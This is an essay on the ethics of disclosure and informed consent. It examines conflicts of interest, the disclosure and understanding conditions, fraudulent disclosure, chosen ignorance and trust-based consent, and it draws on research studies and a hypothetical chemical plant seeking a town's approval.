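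Later work found other side effects of disclosure. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), the same three researchers report that people who learn of a stake may worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation. This is the insult that Brecka worried about, from the hearer's side. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018), Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and become more persuaded, although this effect weakened when they stopped to think about it.

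### When disclosure does help

The experiments on the burden of disclosure also point to some fairly easy improvements. In one, 84 per cent of choosers followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the stake in person, compared with 52 per cent when they learned about it from the experimenters' written instructions. In another, compliance was 92 per cent after personal disclosure, 72 per cent when the disclosure came in a note from someone else and the adviser knew about it, and 47 per cent when the adviser did not know. Trust was about equally low in all three groups, so the source of the disclosure changed the pressure to comply without weakening the warning. For the town, this suggests that the council should publish the company's interests and hold a secret ballot some days after the meeting.

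Disclosure may improve the advice itself if advisers have something to lose. Sah and colleagues cite an experiment by Church and Kuang (2009) in which disclosure could reduce bias when hearers could sanction advisers, and one by Koch and Schmidt (2010) in which reputation and repeated dealings had a similar effect. But disclosure still backfired in the house experiment, which also had repeated dealings, over four rounds. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a new coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

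Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, but doubt that the encouraging ones carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is reasonable for doctors, whose bias is often unconscious, but an experiment with coin jars is not very realistic either. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Sah and colleagues report that research on actual prescribing found that disclosure laws were unlikely to change doctors' behaviour much.

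Disclosure might still work by making conflicts embarrassing. If clients leave advisers who have stakes, other advisers have a reason not to acquire any. This requires that clients can go elsewhere and that people follow the disclosure rules. The University of St Andrews briefing *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) notes that institutions have taken only limited action over breaches of disclosure policies. In a scoping review of research on conflicts of interest in biomedicine, Graham and colleagues (2025) call for more evaluation of remedies other than disclosure.

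Cain thinks disclosure should help people who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, who deal with interested parties all the time. Most patients and house buyers do not know how much to discount, and neither would the residents. McBrayer and Brecka are right that a known stake is a reason to lower one's trust, but a hearer can know of a stake without knowing how far to correct for it. The hearers in the coin-jar experiment knew which way their advisers wanted to push them, but not whether to take off one dollar or ten.

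### From the average to one speaker

The plant's manager could fairly object to being judged by the average for experts with a stake. If 64 in 100 sponsored studies favour the product when 50 would have done so without the sponsorship, most of the favourable studies would have been favourable anyway. The ratio doesn't show which studies are the other 14. Advisers in the experiments also varied. Across the six die-roll experiments, 118 of the 558 advisers who stood to gain from giving bad advice, about one in five, still recommended the better roll. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who disclosed their stake exaggerated by $7.10 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differed from one another) of $6.35. A hearer who took $7.10 off every suggestion would have treated some fairly honest advisers as cheats and still believed too much of what the worst ones wrote.

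This objection is correct because an average bias across a field does not show that a given speaker is biased. A resident who calls the manager a liar because of the Cochrane review has made a mistake. But the residents have to decide how confident to be in what he tells them, not whether he is biased. If they know nothing that sets him apart from other people in his position, the record of those people is relevant evidence.

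The average also deserves more weight when it is larger. The Cochrane figure justifies trusting a single sponsored study somewhat less. The tobacco figures would justify almost ignoring an industry-affiliated author's conclusion that passive smoking is harmless, since authors with those ties seem to have reached it regardless of the evidence.

Experts who resent having their claims discounted can try to earn trust by doing something a biased expert would have reason to avoid, such as registering every test in advance or handing over the raw data. Few sponsors of drug trials do this. The researchers classed the data as available to others in only five of the 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding.

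## What a person must be told and must understand for consent to be valid

Suppose the manager earns the residents' trust, and they vote for the plant. Their consent may still be invalid if he told them too little about the danger or they understood too little of what he said. Philosophers call these requirements the disclosure condition and the understanding condition, and they disagree about which facts, if any, each should cover.

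People often misunderstand the consent forms they sign for medical research. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey by Joffe and colleagues of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Twenty-nine per cent wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, consent is valid only if people understand everything that researchers are required to tell them. On that view, many of these patients did not validly consent.

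Few experts seem willing to accept that result. Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel to agree on which facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores tissue for research. After a second explanation, a third of potential donors still did not understand all the facts the panel had called necessary. Yet for several of those facts, over 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had missed them.

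### Consent as an autonomous decision

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorising an act from merely going along with it, and count only autonomous authorisation as valid consent. To give it, a person must substantially understand the act, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The person can get this understanding from any source, so disclosure is not itself required. In the plant case, however, the residents depend on disclosure because they have no other way to learn about the valves.

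The account also makes the residents' evidence relevant, unlike the usual five elements of informed consent. Dougherty reports that Faden and Beauchamp require a person's beliefs about the act to be at least justified, and that Beauchamp has elsewhere required them to be true. If Guerrero is right that the word of an expert with a stake does not by itself justify belief, a resident who accepts "the danger is slight" on that basis alone has not understood the danger in the required sense, even if the sentence is true. The validity of the residents' consent then depends partly on whether they can reasonably believe the company.

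A common objection concerns people who could have understood but did not bother. In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, Bromwich and Millum (2013) describe Dawn, who wants to join an asthma study that offers a free check-up and up to $260. The consent form is easy to read, but she gets bored after two minutes and goes back to watching television. She tells the doctor that it seems straightforward, and signs. Faden and Beauchamp's account implies that her consent is invalid if she missed the main risks. Bromwich and Millum think it may be valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand.

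The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies that defenders of autonomy could make. The first is that a researcher who notices such a misunderstanding has reason to explain again or recruit somebody else because autonomy matters. The second is that a real opportunity to decide autonomously already gives someone autonomy over the matter. The second reply seems to concede the point, since it no longer requires people to understand what they had the chance to learn. In a University of Oxford seminar talk, recorded as *Waiver or Understanding*, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that we should entirely drop the requirement to understand the standard disclosure.

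Dawn's case does not help the company much, because she ignored a clear form, while the residents have never had the chance to read the records.

### Consent as communication

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill see consent as a transaction between two parties, governed by norms of honest speech. As Dougherty summarises their view, consent depends on successful communication, in which one person discloses the relevant facts and the other understands them. Consent therefore has a disclosure condition and an understanding condition, which cover the same facts.

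Manson and O'Neill's account gives a different result from Faden and Beauchamp's if a resident learns about the valve failures from a leaked memo. She may then understand the danger well enough to authorise the plant autonomously, as Faden and Beauchamp require. But the company has not told her, so the communication that Manson and O'Neill require has not taken place.

Their emphasis on honest dealing does not commit them to enormous consent forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that restoring trust and deterring abuse do not require telling everyone every risk, as long as people can readily get the relevant information if they suspect abuse. A town could then accept a two-page summary if it could open the valve records whenever something seemed wrong. The company in the plant case offers the summary but not the access to records that would make such a short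 disclosure acceptable.

In a passage that Dougherty quotes, Manson and O'Neill also point out that a patient who understands little of a disclosure may reasonably infer that the clinician is trustworthy because "she is not trying to hide anything". That inference is risky when the speaker controls all the information. The company could appear to be hiding nothing by giving a three-hour presentation that left out its two worst plants.

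### The least a person can understand

Millum and Bromwich think that valid consent requires much less understanding than either of these accounts does. They defend this at length in Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, and their 2021 paper applies it to medical research. The person must understand three things:

1. that someone is asking for their consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
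3. what they are consenting to.

A patient who doesn't understand what he is being asked to allow has not consented to it. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient mishears this as a question about traffic, his "yes" does not give the doctor permission. But a patient can agree to an injection without knowing its risks or why the doctor wants to give it. Millum and Bromwich conclude that valid consent does not require understanding risks and purposes, although researchers usually have to disclose both.

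They argue that consent changes one person's duties to another, so to understand what they are consenting to, people must understand that change. If Yusef agrees to let Shannon kiss him, he must understand that she may now press her lips against him. His consent doesn't allow anyone else to kiss him, or allow Shannon to cut his hair. Context supplies many details that a request leaves out, so a nurse who asks to "draw blood" and then takes two pints cannot defend herself by saying that the patient agreed.

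Separating an act from its risks is harder with the plant than with an injection. The company needs the residents' permission only because the plant may harm them. They are therefore permitting exposure to a danger, and they cannot understand that without some idea of what the danger is. Tom Walker, whom Dougherty cites, also proposes that a patient must understand a procedure under the descriptions that would make it wrong to perform without specific consent. "Building a plant" is probably not such a description, but "exposing the neighbours to chlorine" is.

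The example of the nurse also suggests a limit on what the residents' consent permits. Residents who agreed to a slight danger have arguably not agreed to a serious one, even if the company misread its records in good faith. A company that said "we think the danger is slight, but we could be badly wrong" would be asking them to consent to more, and some would probably refuse.

### Withholding facts as a form of control

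Millum and Bromwich do not think people have to understand the risks, so they need another explanation of why researchers must disclose the risks. They develop one from two cases about a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

In Case 1, the researcher knows only about A and B. Nobody yet knows about C or D. She tells a volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands this and agrees to take the drug.

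In Case 2, the researcher also knows about C. She again tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks, but she does not mention C. He understands what she says and agrees.

The consent seems valid in Case 1 and invalid in Case 2, even though the two volunteers know the same facts and are equally able to protect their interests or act on their values. The difference must therefore lie in what the researcher did. In Case 2 she decided what the volunteer would get to consider, and so took over part of his decision. Bromwich and Millum compare this with coercion, which also makes consent involuntary by putting somebody else in control.

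If valid consent required a volunteer to understand every relevant fact, nobody could consent to medical research, because researchers do not know all the relevant facts either. A defender of the standard view might therefore require the volunteer to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. This gives the right verdicts, but Bromwich and Millum object that it does not explain them. Whether the volunteer understands what he is agreeing to depends on his own mind and on the drug, and it is hard to see how a fact in the researcher's mind could change it.

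Valid consent does not require him to understand everything he *could* have known. Suppose that in Case 1 an acquaintance of his has just read an unpublished study that mentions C. He could have learned about C from her, but her silence surely does not invalidate his consent to the researcher.

These arguments work well against the idea that people must be told certain facts only because they must understand them. They do less damage to Faden and Beauchamp's account as a whole, which separately requires that nobody else substantially controls the decision. That requirement could be grounds for condemning Case 2. Bromwich and Millum themselves note that their explanation of disclosure is compatible with treating consent as autonomous authorisation. The dispute over how much people must understand therefore remains open.

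Bromwich and Millum call what happens in Case 2 *fraudulent disclosure*. It occurs, even without bad intentions, when someone asks another person to waive a right and, in describing the act, voluntarily withholds or misrepresents something they know, despite having reason to believe it would affect the other person's decision. The later paper adds the condition that the other person would reasonably expect to be told it.

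Their main historical example is the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. In 1963, three researchers there injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The physician who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance, and said that a lump would form and disappear within a few weeks. He did not say that the cells were cancerous or that the procedure was an experiment. The researchers considered the cancer immaterial, since the body would react to any foreign cells, and thought that mentioning it would only frighten people.

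The standard view treats these patients and Dawn alike, because none of them understood everything they should have been told. Bromwich and Millum distinguish them because Dawn's doctor gave her the facts, whereas the hospital's researchers withheld one. The researchers' worry about how patients would react is evidence that they expected the word "cancer" to influence the decision. The same reasoning applies to the company's managers, who thought the valve failure counts would alarm people needlessly. They may be right about the valves, but they cannot say the counts are irrelevant to the residents' decision if they withheld them for fear that residents would refuse.

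Doctors sometimes claim a privilege to withhold information that would severely harm a patient. Bromwich and Millum reply that this privilege could not excuse the researchers, because the injections were not for the patients' benefit. It could not excuse the company either, because the plant it wants to build is not meant to improve the residents' health.

Their account also covers disclosures that are complete but useless. In one case, Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease, is thinking of joining a study. The enthusiastic researcher warns her, in words from a real consent form, of a possible "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart". He has good reason to think she can't understand this, so he controls her decision almost as much as if he had said nothing. A company that answered every question by handing over failure logs in engineers' codes would be doing the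 same.

Confidentiality is more difficult. A volunteer who has vowed not to support adulterers might ask whether the researchers have ever been unfaithful to their partners. Bromwich and Millum say the researchers may keep this private if they make clear that they are withholding it. But they do not let researchers create their own excuses for withholding information. If a researcher accepts money to sign a contract that forbids her to reveal a drug's risks, telling volunteers about the contract is not enough. She already had a duty to tell them the risks, so she was not free to sign. A company that had promised its valve supplier never to publish failure rates would be in much the same position.

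### Objections to the control account

If disclosure is meant to prevent illegitimate control, it should matter less when nobody else is involved. *Self-censorship*, a paper on whether journals should publish scientists' experiments on themselves, accepts this, arguing that the worry about such control surely disappears when the researcher and the participant are the same person. In the plant case, at the other extreme, one party holds all the facts and another bears the danger.

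The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses patients who still misunderstand a serious risk after an excellent explanation. The doctor has not deceived or controlled them but should surely try to explain again, which is hard to explain if disclosure serves only to prevent abuse. The encyclopedia also mentions Keren and Lev's proposal that consent can be valid despite poor comprehension if people know that their comprehension is poor and withhold judgement accordingly. On that view, a resident who says "I have no idea how dangerous it is, but I accept" may be in a better position to consent than one who is confidently wrong.

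Millum and Bromwich answer that a doctor can have other duties besides obtaining valid consent. They imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window and asks no questions. His consent may be valid, but enrolling him may still be wrong, because researchers have some duty to help people make good decisions. This duty becomes more demanding as the stakes rise.

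This answer is reasonable for doctors but protects the residents less. Millum and Bromwich base the duty on the beneficence that researchers and clinicians plausibly owe to the people in their care. It is much less clear that a chemical company owes its neighbours beneficence. If it does not, a town that understood little more than that it was voting on a plant could give valid consent, and the company would have no further duty to make sure the residents understood the danger.

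Dougherty objects that not every failure to disclose is a form of control. A researcher who stops giving out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them fails in her duty, but she is not controlling anyone or committing fraud. Students can also complain if a professor's sloppy course description misled them into taking the course, even though the professor was merely lazy. Both examples suggest that disclosure has a broader purpose than preventing control.

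### The duty to help someone decide

Dougherty finds that purpose in an example from Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste in order to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a short cut across the site is injured. Whether the pedestrian is responsible depends both on what the pedestrian was thinking and on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and publicised the risk. The officials had what Dougherty calls facilitative duties, or duties to put the pedestrian in a good enough position to choose.

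Under his *Facilitative Duty Principle*, if X has a duty to help Y decide, and X's breach of that duty explains Y's choice, then X cannot use the choice to justify interfering with Y's body, property or anything else under Y's authority. For example, if a surgeon does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the patient would have refused had he known, the surgeon cannot use the patient's signature to justify the operation.

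The word "explains" matters because a patient who would have agreed even if told the missing fact can complain of negligence, but not that the operation went ahead without valid consent. In the plant case, the same silence about valves could therefore invalidate one resident's consent but not that of a neighbour who wanted a job at the plant and would have voted yes anyway.

Dougherty limits the duty to disclose to information of which the researcher "can reasonably be expected to be aware". In one case, a researcher in 1900 gives a patient a radium enema and discloses every risk he knows of. He does not mention radiation because nobody has discovered that it is dangerous. In another, a researcher in 2000 gives the same enema, knows about the danger and does not disclose it. Only the patient in 2000 can say that a failure to disclose invalidated the consent.

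The person consenting has responsibilities too. Under the *Voluntary Ignorance Principle*, a person can choose not to learn some facts and still give valid consent, provided the other party has properly disclosed those facts. If the officials put up a detailed sign and the pedestrian stops reading after "Warning", the pedestrian cannot blame the officials for what he or she didn't read.

Under the *Assumed Risk Principle*, people who try and fail to understand certain facts in a disclosure can still give valid consent by accepting the risk that comes with their ignorance. Dougherty argues that people can know that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without grasping what the side effects are. Knowing roughly how likely and how bad they are may be enough. Dougherty is replying to the objection that people cannot accept a risk they do not understand, just as a novice diver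 who has never heard of water pressure can hardly accept its dangers.

Residents who cannot follow the chemistry could accept the plant's risks in this way, because they learn from "the danger is slight" roughly how large the risks are. But their consent then depends almost entirely on the claim that the company has most reason to distort and that they are least able to check. The principle also applies only after the company has fulfilled its duty to disclose.

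Dougherty adds a requirement that does not depend on what the person seeking consent could have done. In his example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10 per cent risk that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic and the refugee share no language. The medic offers by gesture to pull the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

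The medic has done everything possible to explain, but the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. Dougherty concludes that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, and that the medic must do what is in the refugee's best interests. Under his *Absolute Position Principle*, X cannot rely on Y's choice if X knows that Y made it because Y was not well enough placed to choose. To be well enough placed, Y must, among other things, understand the alternatives and the main risks and benefits. Millum and Bromwich's three requirements seem to be met here, since the refugee knows that the medic is asking permission to pull and knows how to refuse. But Dougherty's verdict seems more plausible, given the 50 per cent chance of paralysis.

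Dougherty thinks that even a thumbs-down given in ignorance could make it harder to justify moving the refugee, because a refusal can have moral force with less information than consent needs. Residents who vote against the plant because of a false rumour have therefore still withheld their permission, and the company cannot go ahead on the ground that they were misinformed.

Dougherty has both influenced Bromwich and Millum and been influenced by them. He had argued in earlier work that it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex, whatever the lie is about. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum agree but say that he ran the disclosure and understanding requirements together. Dougherty's 2020 paper separates the two, and also distinguishes the disclosure that consent requires from disclosure required for other reasons. Suppose a politician illegally conceals a donation,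 and a neighbour who would not have invited him to dinner had she known about it does so. The politician is not trespassing in her home, because the law requires the disclosure for the public's benefit, not to help people choose their guests.

The manager's bonus would be a borderline example of this if the residents could inspect the records themselves. But since they have only his word, they need to know about his bonus to judge how dangerous the plant is. Hiding it could invalidate their consent.

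### When the company chose not to look

Now suppose that solvent is seeping into the groundwater under the company's older plants. An engineer once suggested a cheap survey, but a manager turned it down because the company would have had to tell the next town about anything it found. At the meeting, the company discloses every danger it knows of and adds that there may be others. The residents understand what they are told and vote yes, although they would have refused if they had known about the solvent.

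Under Beauchamp's requirement of true beliefs, the residents' consent is invalid if they believe their wells will be safe. But it would also be invalid if no science could yet have detected the solvent, so this standard does not distinguish the company from the researcher of 1900. If justified beliefs are enough, the consent's validity depends on whether the residents had good reason to think the company's list was reasonably complete. Since they knew the company had a stake, they probably should not have assumed it had looked everywhere.

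The other accounts depend more on why the company stayed silent. The table assumes that the residents would have refused if they had known of the danger.

| Why the company did not mention the danger | Bromwich and Millum | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known of it | Consent can be valid | Consent can be valid |
| The company knew and kept quiet | Invalid | Invalid |
| The company was careless and missed what others in its field knew | Consent can be valid, but the company failed in a duty to know | Invalid |
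| The company chose not to find out | Invalid | Invalid |

In a third drug case, the researcher does not know about risk D, although the medical literature has reported it widely. Bromwich and Millum say that she has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field and has wronged the volunteer. But his consent may still be valid, because she was as ignorant as he was and so gained no control over his decision.

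They treat chosen ignorance differently, though only in a footnote, where they say that a researcher exercises illegitimate control if she decides not to learn something she has reason to believe would matter to the volunteer. This seems right, but it does not fit their definition of fraudulent disclosure, which applies only to things the speaker *knows*. The manager does not know about the solvent, or even whether a survey would have found anything.

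Their underlying idea still explains the verdict. The researcher in Case 2 was wrong to decide which facts the volunteer would get to consider, and the manager did the same when he cancelled the survey. Their definition also applies in a simpler way. The manager does know that nobody has tested the groundwater, and the residents would want to know this and would reasonably expect him to tell them. By keeping quiet, he has withheld a known fact and made "there may be unknown risks" misleading, because most people who heard that sentence would assume that the company had made the obvious checks.

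On this reading, the company could partly repair its disclosure by saying "we have never tested the groundwater, and we decided not to". The residents could then demand a test or vote no. But frankness may not be enough, since the researcher who signed the contract of silence was also frank, and she was still at fault for making herself unable to tell people what they needed to know. The residents could perhaps release the company from its duty to test, much as someone who agrees to a surprise gives up the right to hear what it is, but only if they knew that there had been no test.

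Dougherty's limit covers both carelessness and chosen ignorance, because in either case the company could reasonably have been expected to know about the solvent. This is an advantage when the party asking for consent has a stake. A company that profits from not knowing has little reason to look hard, and its managers may never admit, even to themselves, why they put off a survey. Under Bromwich and Millum's account, the validity of the residents' consent could depend on whether the manager avoided the survey or merely forgot about it. Dougherty's limit makes validity depend instead on what a company in that position ought to have found out, which an outside engineer could judge.

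The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors must disclose. The professional standard requires what doctors conventionally mention, the reasonable person standard requires what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard requires what the particular patient would find pertinent. The professional standard was once dominant but has lost much of its influence in American, English and Welsh courts. It would be especially weak as a test of what companies should investigate, because if no chemical company surveyed its groundwater, every company would meet the standard even though the neighbours would not learn what was in their own wells.

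## Whether trust can take the place of understanding

Many people who agree to take part in medical research have not read the form they sign, or have read it without understanding it. They agree because they trust the researcher. This is trust-based consent, in which a person consents because they trust the party asking, without assessing the information themselves. If it can be valid, a resident who knows nothing about valves might validly consent to the plant just by trusting the company. Its defenders write mostly about medicine, and the evidence that people consent this way also comes from medicine.

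### People who sign because they trust the researcher

Researchers in Copenhagen who were studying how chemicals pass from mother to foetus asked women to donate their fresh placentas at a hospital information meeting the day before their planned Caesareans. The families had until the next morning to decide, and most said yes. In *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation*, Lind, Mose and Knudsen (2007) describe what they observed at these meetings and heard in 19 later interviews with parents. Many donors had not read the leaflet before signing. They trusted the researcher in front of them, and one said there was no point in reading "all that ethical stuff" because people already know what it says. Yet all but one thought it was important to be asked.

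Joining a drug trial is a more serious decision than giving away a placenta, where the family loses little because the hospital would otherwise throw it out. *Exploring the Decision-Making Process of People Living with HIV* (Feijoo-Cid, Arreciado Marañón and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people in trials of HIV drugs at a research site in Argentina. The consent forms could be more than 30 pages long. Patients had up to an hour to read them, and then usually spent 45 minutes to an hour asking questions. Five of the 11 agreed immediately. Patients found the forms unintelligible but felt well informed after talking to a doctor. They decided largely on trust in the doctors, in the site's reputation, or in the trial system, which they expected to give them better care than the public services.

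For *All you Need is Trust?*, Jayasinghe, Chamika and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people in Colombo whom a biobank had asked for genetic material, including some who had refused. Few could say what such research was for, and one man had got his idea of DNA tests from films. But they were careful about whom to trust. Criminals in the area had been posing as researchers, so people wanted to see identity cards and official approval, and one man asked a doctor whether the programme was genuine. Asked about future uses of her sample, one woman said she did not need the details: "Only trust is required."

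For *"A Question of Trust" and "a Leap of Faith"*, Kennedy, Huxtable and colleagues (2021) spoke to seven households that had let a Bristol research project install cameras and other sensors in their homes. The participants had some difficulty understanding and remembering what the researchers had told them, but were satisfied with how they had given consent. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that autonomy matters but trust appears to matter most. Five of the seven households already had a link with the university running the project, which probably made it easier to trust.

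These studies are too small to show how common trust-based consent is, and only the Colombo study included people who had refused. Some participants may also have forgotten things they once understood. But the studies do show that people who ignore the information about a procedure may still look carefully at whoever is proposing it. A conference abstract from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) explains this as a way of saving effort, in which people judge how much thought a decision needs partly by how important it seems and partly by how trustworthy the people and setting appear. On this account, someone who has decided that the researcher is honest has less reason to read all the information.

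### Whether trust protects what consent is for

Kongsholm and Kappel (2017), in *Is Consent Based on Trust Morally Inferior to Consent Based on Information?*, answer no to the question in their title. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Valid consent matters because of four values: autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation.
2. Under appropriate conditions, consent based on trust protects these values at least as well as consent based on information.
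3. Under those conditions, therefore, consent based on trust is not morally inferior.

Kongsholm and Kappel appeal to ordinary life to argue that consent based on trust can be autonomous, in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor*. People often act on a proposal because they trust whoever made it, even when their own well-being is at stake. For instance, a walker may follow a mountain guide across a glacier without asking about the route, and nobody would normally call that irresponsible. Kongsholm and Kappel think joining a study is similar enough to be judged the same way. Faden and Beauchamp, who require substantial understanding, could say that the walker has made a sensible decision but not an informed one.

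The argument is persuasive largely because information protects patients imperfectly. In *An Exploratory Study on Information Manipulation by Doctors*, a survey of doctors across Japan, more than 60 per cent of respondents said they had manipulated information when seeking consent. A patient who studies a slanted explanation is not much better protected than one who ignores it. Information does not prevent exploitation either, since a person with no other way to get treatment may fully understand an unfair offer and still accept it. In her doctoral thesis, *Beyond "Good Governance"*, Kongsholm (2017) argues that social and cultural circumstances can make people vulnerable to exploitation in ways that simply counting harms and benefits would not reveal.

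However, trust could be no worse than information and still not be good enough. Much also depends on the "appropriate conditions", which include the trusted party being trustworthy. If a researcher is honest and competent, people who trust her and people who study her leaflet are both fairly safe. If she is careless, those who study the leaflet may at least notice that it mentions liver damage. Information is most useful when trust is misplaced, and the conditions exclude that case.

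Kongsholm and Kappel could reply that the leaflet protects only people who believe it. Segerdahl similarly argues in *Consent based on trust rather than information?* that people would hardly believe a researcher they did not trust, so trust and information are two dimensions of the same consent, not two kinds of consent. This is certainly true of the plant case, where a resident who studies the company's presentation relies on the company's honesty almost as much as one who stays at home and votes yes.

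Trust is a weaker substitute for understanding when people have false beliefs about what they are agreeing to. A woman in the Colombo study expected the researchers to tell her about any diseases they found, although her information sheet clearly said that they would not report any results from her genetic sample. She may have been right that the researchers were honest, but she was trusting them to do something they had never agreed to do. Doctors call this confusion of research with treatment the therapeutic misconception. Jayasinghe and colleagues defend consent based on "informed trust" if the researchers deserve the trust and the decision to trust them is itself informed. But they distinguish missing information from mistaken beliefs, which they hold researchers must correct.

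Kongsholm herself met the same problem in rural Pakistan, where families gave blood for genetic research. According to ScienceNordic's *Patients in Pakistan donate DNA to European research*, some donors thought the samples would be used to create treatments for their sick children, and some even expected the children to be sent abroad to be cured. Kongsholm, Lassen and Sandøe conclude that researchers should supplement trusting relationships with efforts to ensure donors understand what research is and how to opt out. This conclusion is compatible with the 2017 paper's argument but narrows it, because although trust may make up for not knowing something, it also gives people less reason to look for their own mistakes.

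The Argentine interviews raise a problem about voluntariness. One patient said that someone who has just been diagnosed and needs treatment has no decision to make and simply joins the trial. Feijoo-Cid and colleagues nevertheless conclude that enrolling on trust was compatible with all four values. They may be right that trust did not cause the pressure, since a patient who understood every page would have been just as frightened. But fear can make people trust more readily. *Informed consent in clinical trials*, a study of four Danish hospitals, warns that close relationships with staff can make chronically ill patients less critical of the trials they join and less aware of the risks.

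### When someone has manufactured the trust

A researcher can also work to be trusted. Lind and colleagues describe the consent forms in Copenhagen as props in a performance. Parents who did not read the forms still wanted them there, as a sign that the study was being run properly. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* lists five common ways of performing trustworthiness in health research: consent, anonymisation, public engagement, openness and accountability. An honest organisation has good reasons to do all five, but a dishonest one can copy the visible parts by printing forms, holding a public meeting and sending a friendly person to answer questions.

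A company that creates trust by choosing a likeable speaker influences people's decisions without giving them any reason to think the danger is slight. This is an objection to the claim that trust protects people from manipulation at least as well as information does. One woman in Colombo said she trusted her interviewer because of the way he talked. That may have been a good judgement, but a practised fraudster would have talked the same way.

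Defenders of trust-based consent can reply that they mean justified trust, and that people are not always passive. Lind and colleagues saw parents ask critical questions before agreeing, and call this "trust-work". *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* proposes a further safeguard, similar to Baier's test, which is that trust always comes with a proviso of hypothetical transparency. The trusted party's relevant actions and motives must be ones that could be revealed to the person who trusts. A hospital that sent a researcher to a meeting so that parents could ask questions could tell them so, but a company could hardly tell residents that it had sent its most charming manager to keep them from asking any.

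The reply works, but it makes trust-based consent more demanding. The person no longer needs to know much about the procedure, but does need good evidence about the other party, of a kind that an untrustworthy party could not easily produce. The Colombo man who asked an outside doctor had better evidence than the woman who liked her interviewer's manner. But he learned only that the programme existed and had government approval, because the doctor could not tell him about its results.

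### Whether a trusted speaker can pass on understanding

Suppose instead that valid consent always requires understanding. Trust could still be enough if people could get that understanding from a speaker they trusted. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, reports that on the standard view in social epistemology, testimony can transmit knowledge but cannot transmit understanding in the same way. One argument for this view is that understanding takes more mental effort than knowledge does.

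For example, an engineer tells a resident not to shelter in the basement during a chlorine leak. If the engineer is reliable, the resident now knows that basements are dangerous. She understands why only when she sees that chlorine will sink into them because it is heavier than air. The engineer can tell her that chlorine is heavy, but she has to connect that fact to the danger herself. In a later paper, *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti describes the position of prominent philosophers who hold that others can only put us in a position to understand. Walters (2025) disagrees in *Transmitting Understanding*, arguing that understanding can be transmitted through a three-stage process.

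Consent may not depend on who is right, because it seldom requires that kind of understanding. A patient needs to know that an anaesthetic occasionally kills people, not how it does so. A doctor can simply tell people most of the facts that Dougherty thinks they must grasp, such as the main risks and the alternatives, and most of those on Millum and Bromwich's shorter list. A patient who listens to a trustworthy doctor and believes her can therefore have all the understanding that consent requires, even if the standard view is correct.

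But this helps only people who have heard the facts. The parents who did not read the leaflet relied on the researcher not to ask for anything unreasonable, without learning the study's details. Their trust took the place of understanding, so it needs a different defence.

### Handing the decision to someone else

Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, offers such a defence. Dougherty divides what people must understand into descriptive information, which is about what the act is, and contextual information, which covers such matters as its risks and purpose. He holds that valid consent requires both. Martin argues that either can be enough if the question is only whether the consent changes people's rights and duties. He then adds trustworthiness as a third kind of information that can do the same work. His argument is based on delegation, and can be set out in four steps:

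1. Consent and delegation are related, because both change what someone is morally permitted to do.
2. Delegation often depends on trust, not on descriptive or contextual information.
3. If trustworthiness can do this work in delegation, it can also do it in consent.
4. Information that someone is trustworthy can therefore satisfy the understanding condition.

Suppose Ana is going abroad and authorises her brother to sell her flat. She does not know who will buy it, when, or for how much, but she knows that her brother is careful and honest. If he accepts a reasonable offer, Ana cannot complain that she never agreed to that buyer or that price.

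Some research volunteers see their own consent much this way. UK Biobank holds samples and health data from half a million people for use in research that nobody could fully predict when they joined. Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, held 12 focus groups with 94 participants, who generally wanted the biobank to decide what research to allow. One advised it to "choose your researchers carefully and let them get on with it". The participants thought that asking for consent again would waste money and slow research. They were probably among the biobank's keener supporters, and one of its staff attended every group, but their position is reasonable.

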